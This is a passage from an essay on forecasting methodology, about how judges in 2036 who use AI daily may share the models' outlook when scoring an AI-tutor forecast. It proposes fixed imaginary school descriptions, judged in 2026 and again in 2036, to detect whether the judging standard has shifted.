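None of these methods can produce an unexposed panel if every expert has already been exposed. By 2036 the judges may have used AI systems every working day for a decade to summarise papers, draft articles and test ideas. Even if the 80% forecast was perfectly sealed, their idea of what it means for a tutor to be "essential" could come partly from the same family of models that produced the forecast. Comparing sealed with published forecasts won't detect this, because the shared outlook affects both equally.

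The models learned from people, so even clear agreement between the models and the judges wouldn't prove that the models had influenced anyone. Spiro compared the kinds of question on which people and AI models tended to forecast too high or too low. The two patterns already matched closely before ChatGPT came out, with a correlation of 0.87, although this was calculated from only five categories of question.

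To check later whether the experts' standard has changed, the organiser could give experts in 2026 short descriptions of imaginary schools and ask in which of them AI tutors are essential. In one, lessons stop when the software fails, and in another, pupils use it only for homework. The 2036 panel could judge the same descriptions before it looks at any real schools. If the 2026 experts called AI tutors essential in 3 of 20 schools and the 2036 panel calls them essential in 11, the standard has changed, and the organiser could score the forecast under both standards.

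The comparison wouldn't show why the standard had moved. Ten years of experience with AI tutors might have taught the judges something the experts of 2026 couldn't know, or they might have picked up the view from their software. Today's experts already use AI, so the 2026 answers aren't free of its influence. But they are probably the least exposed answers anyone will be able to collect.
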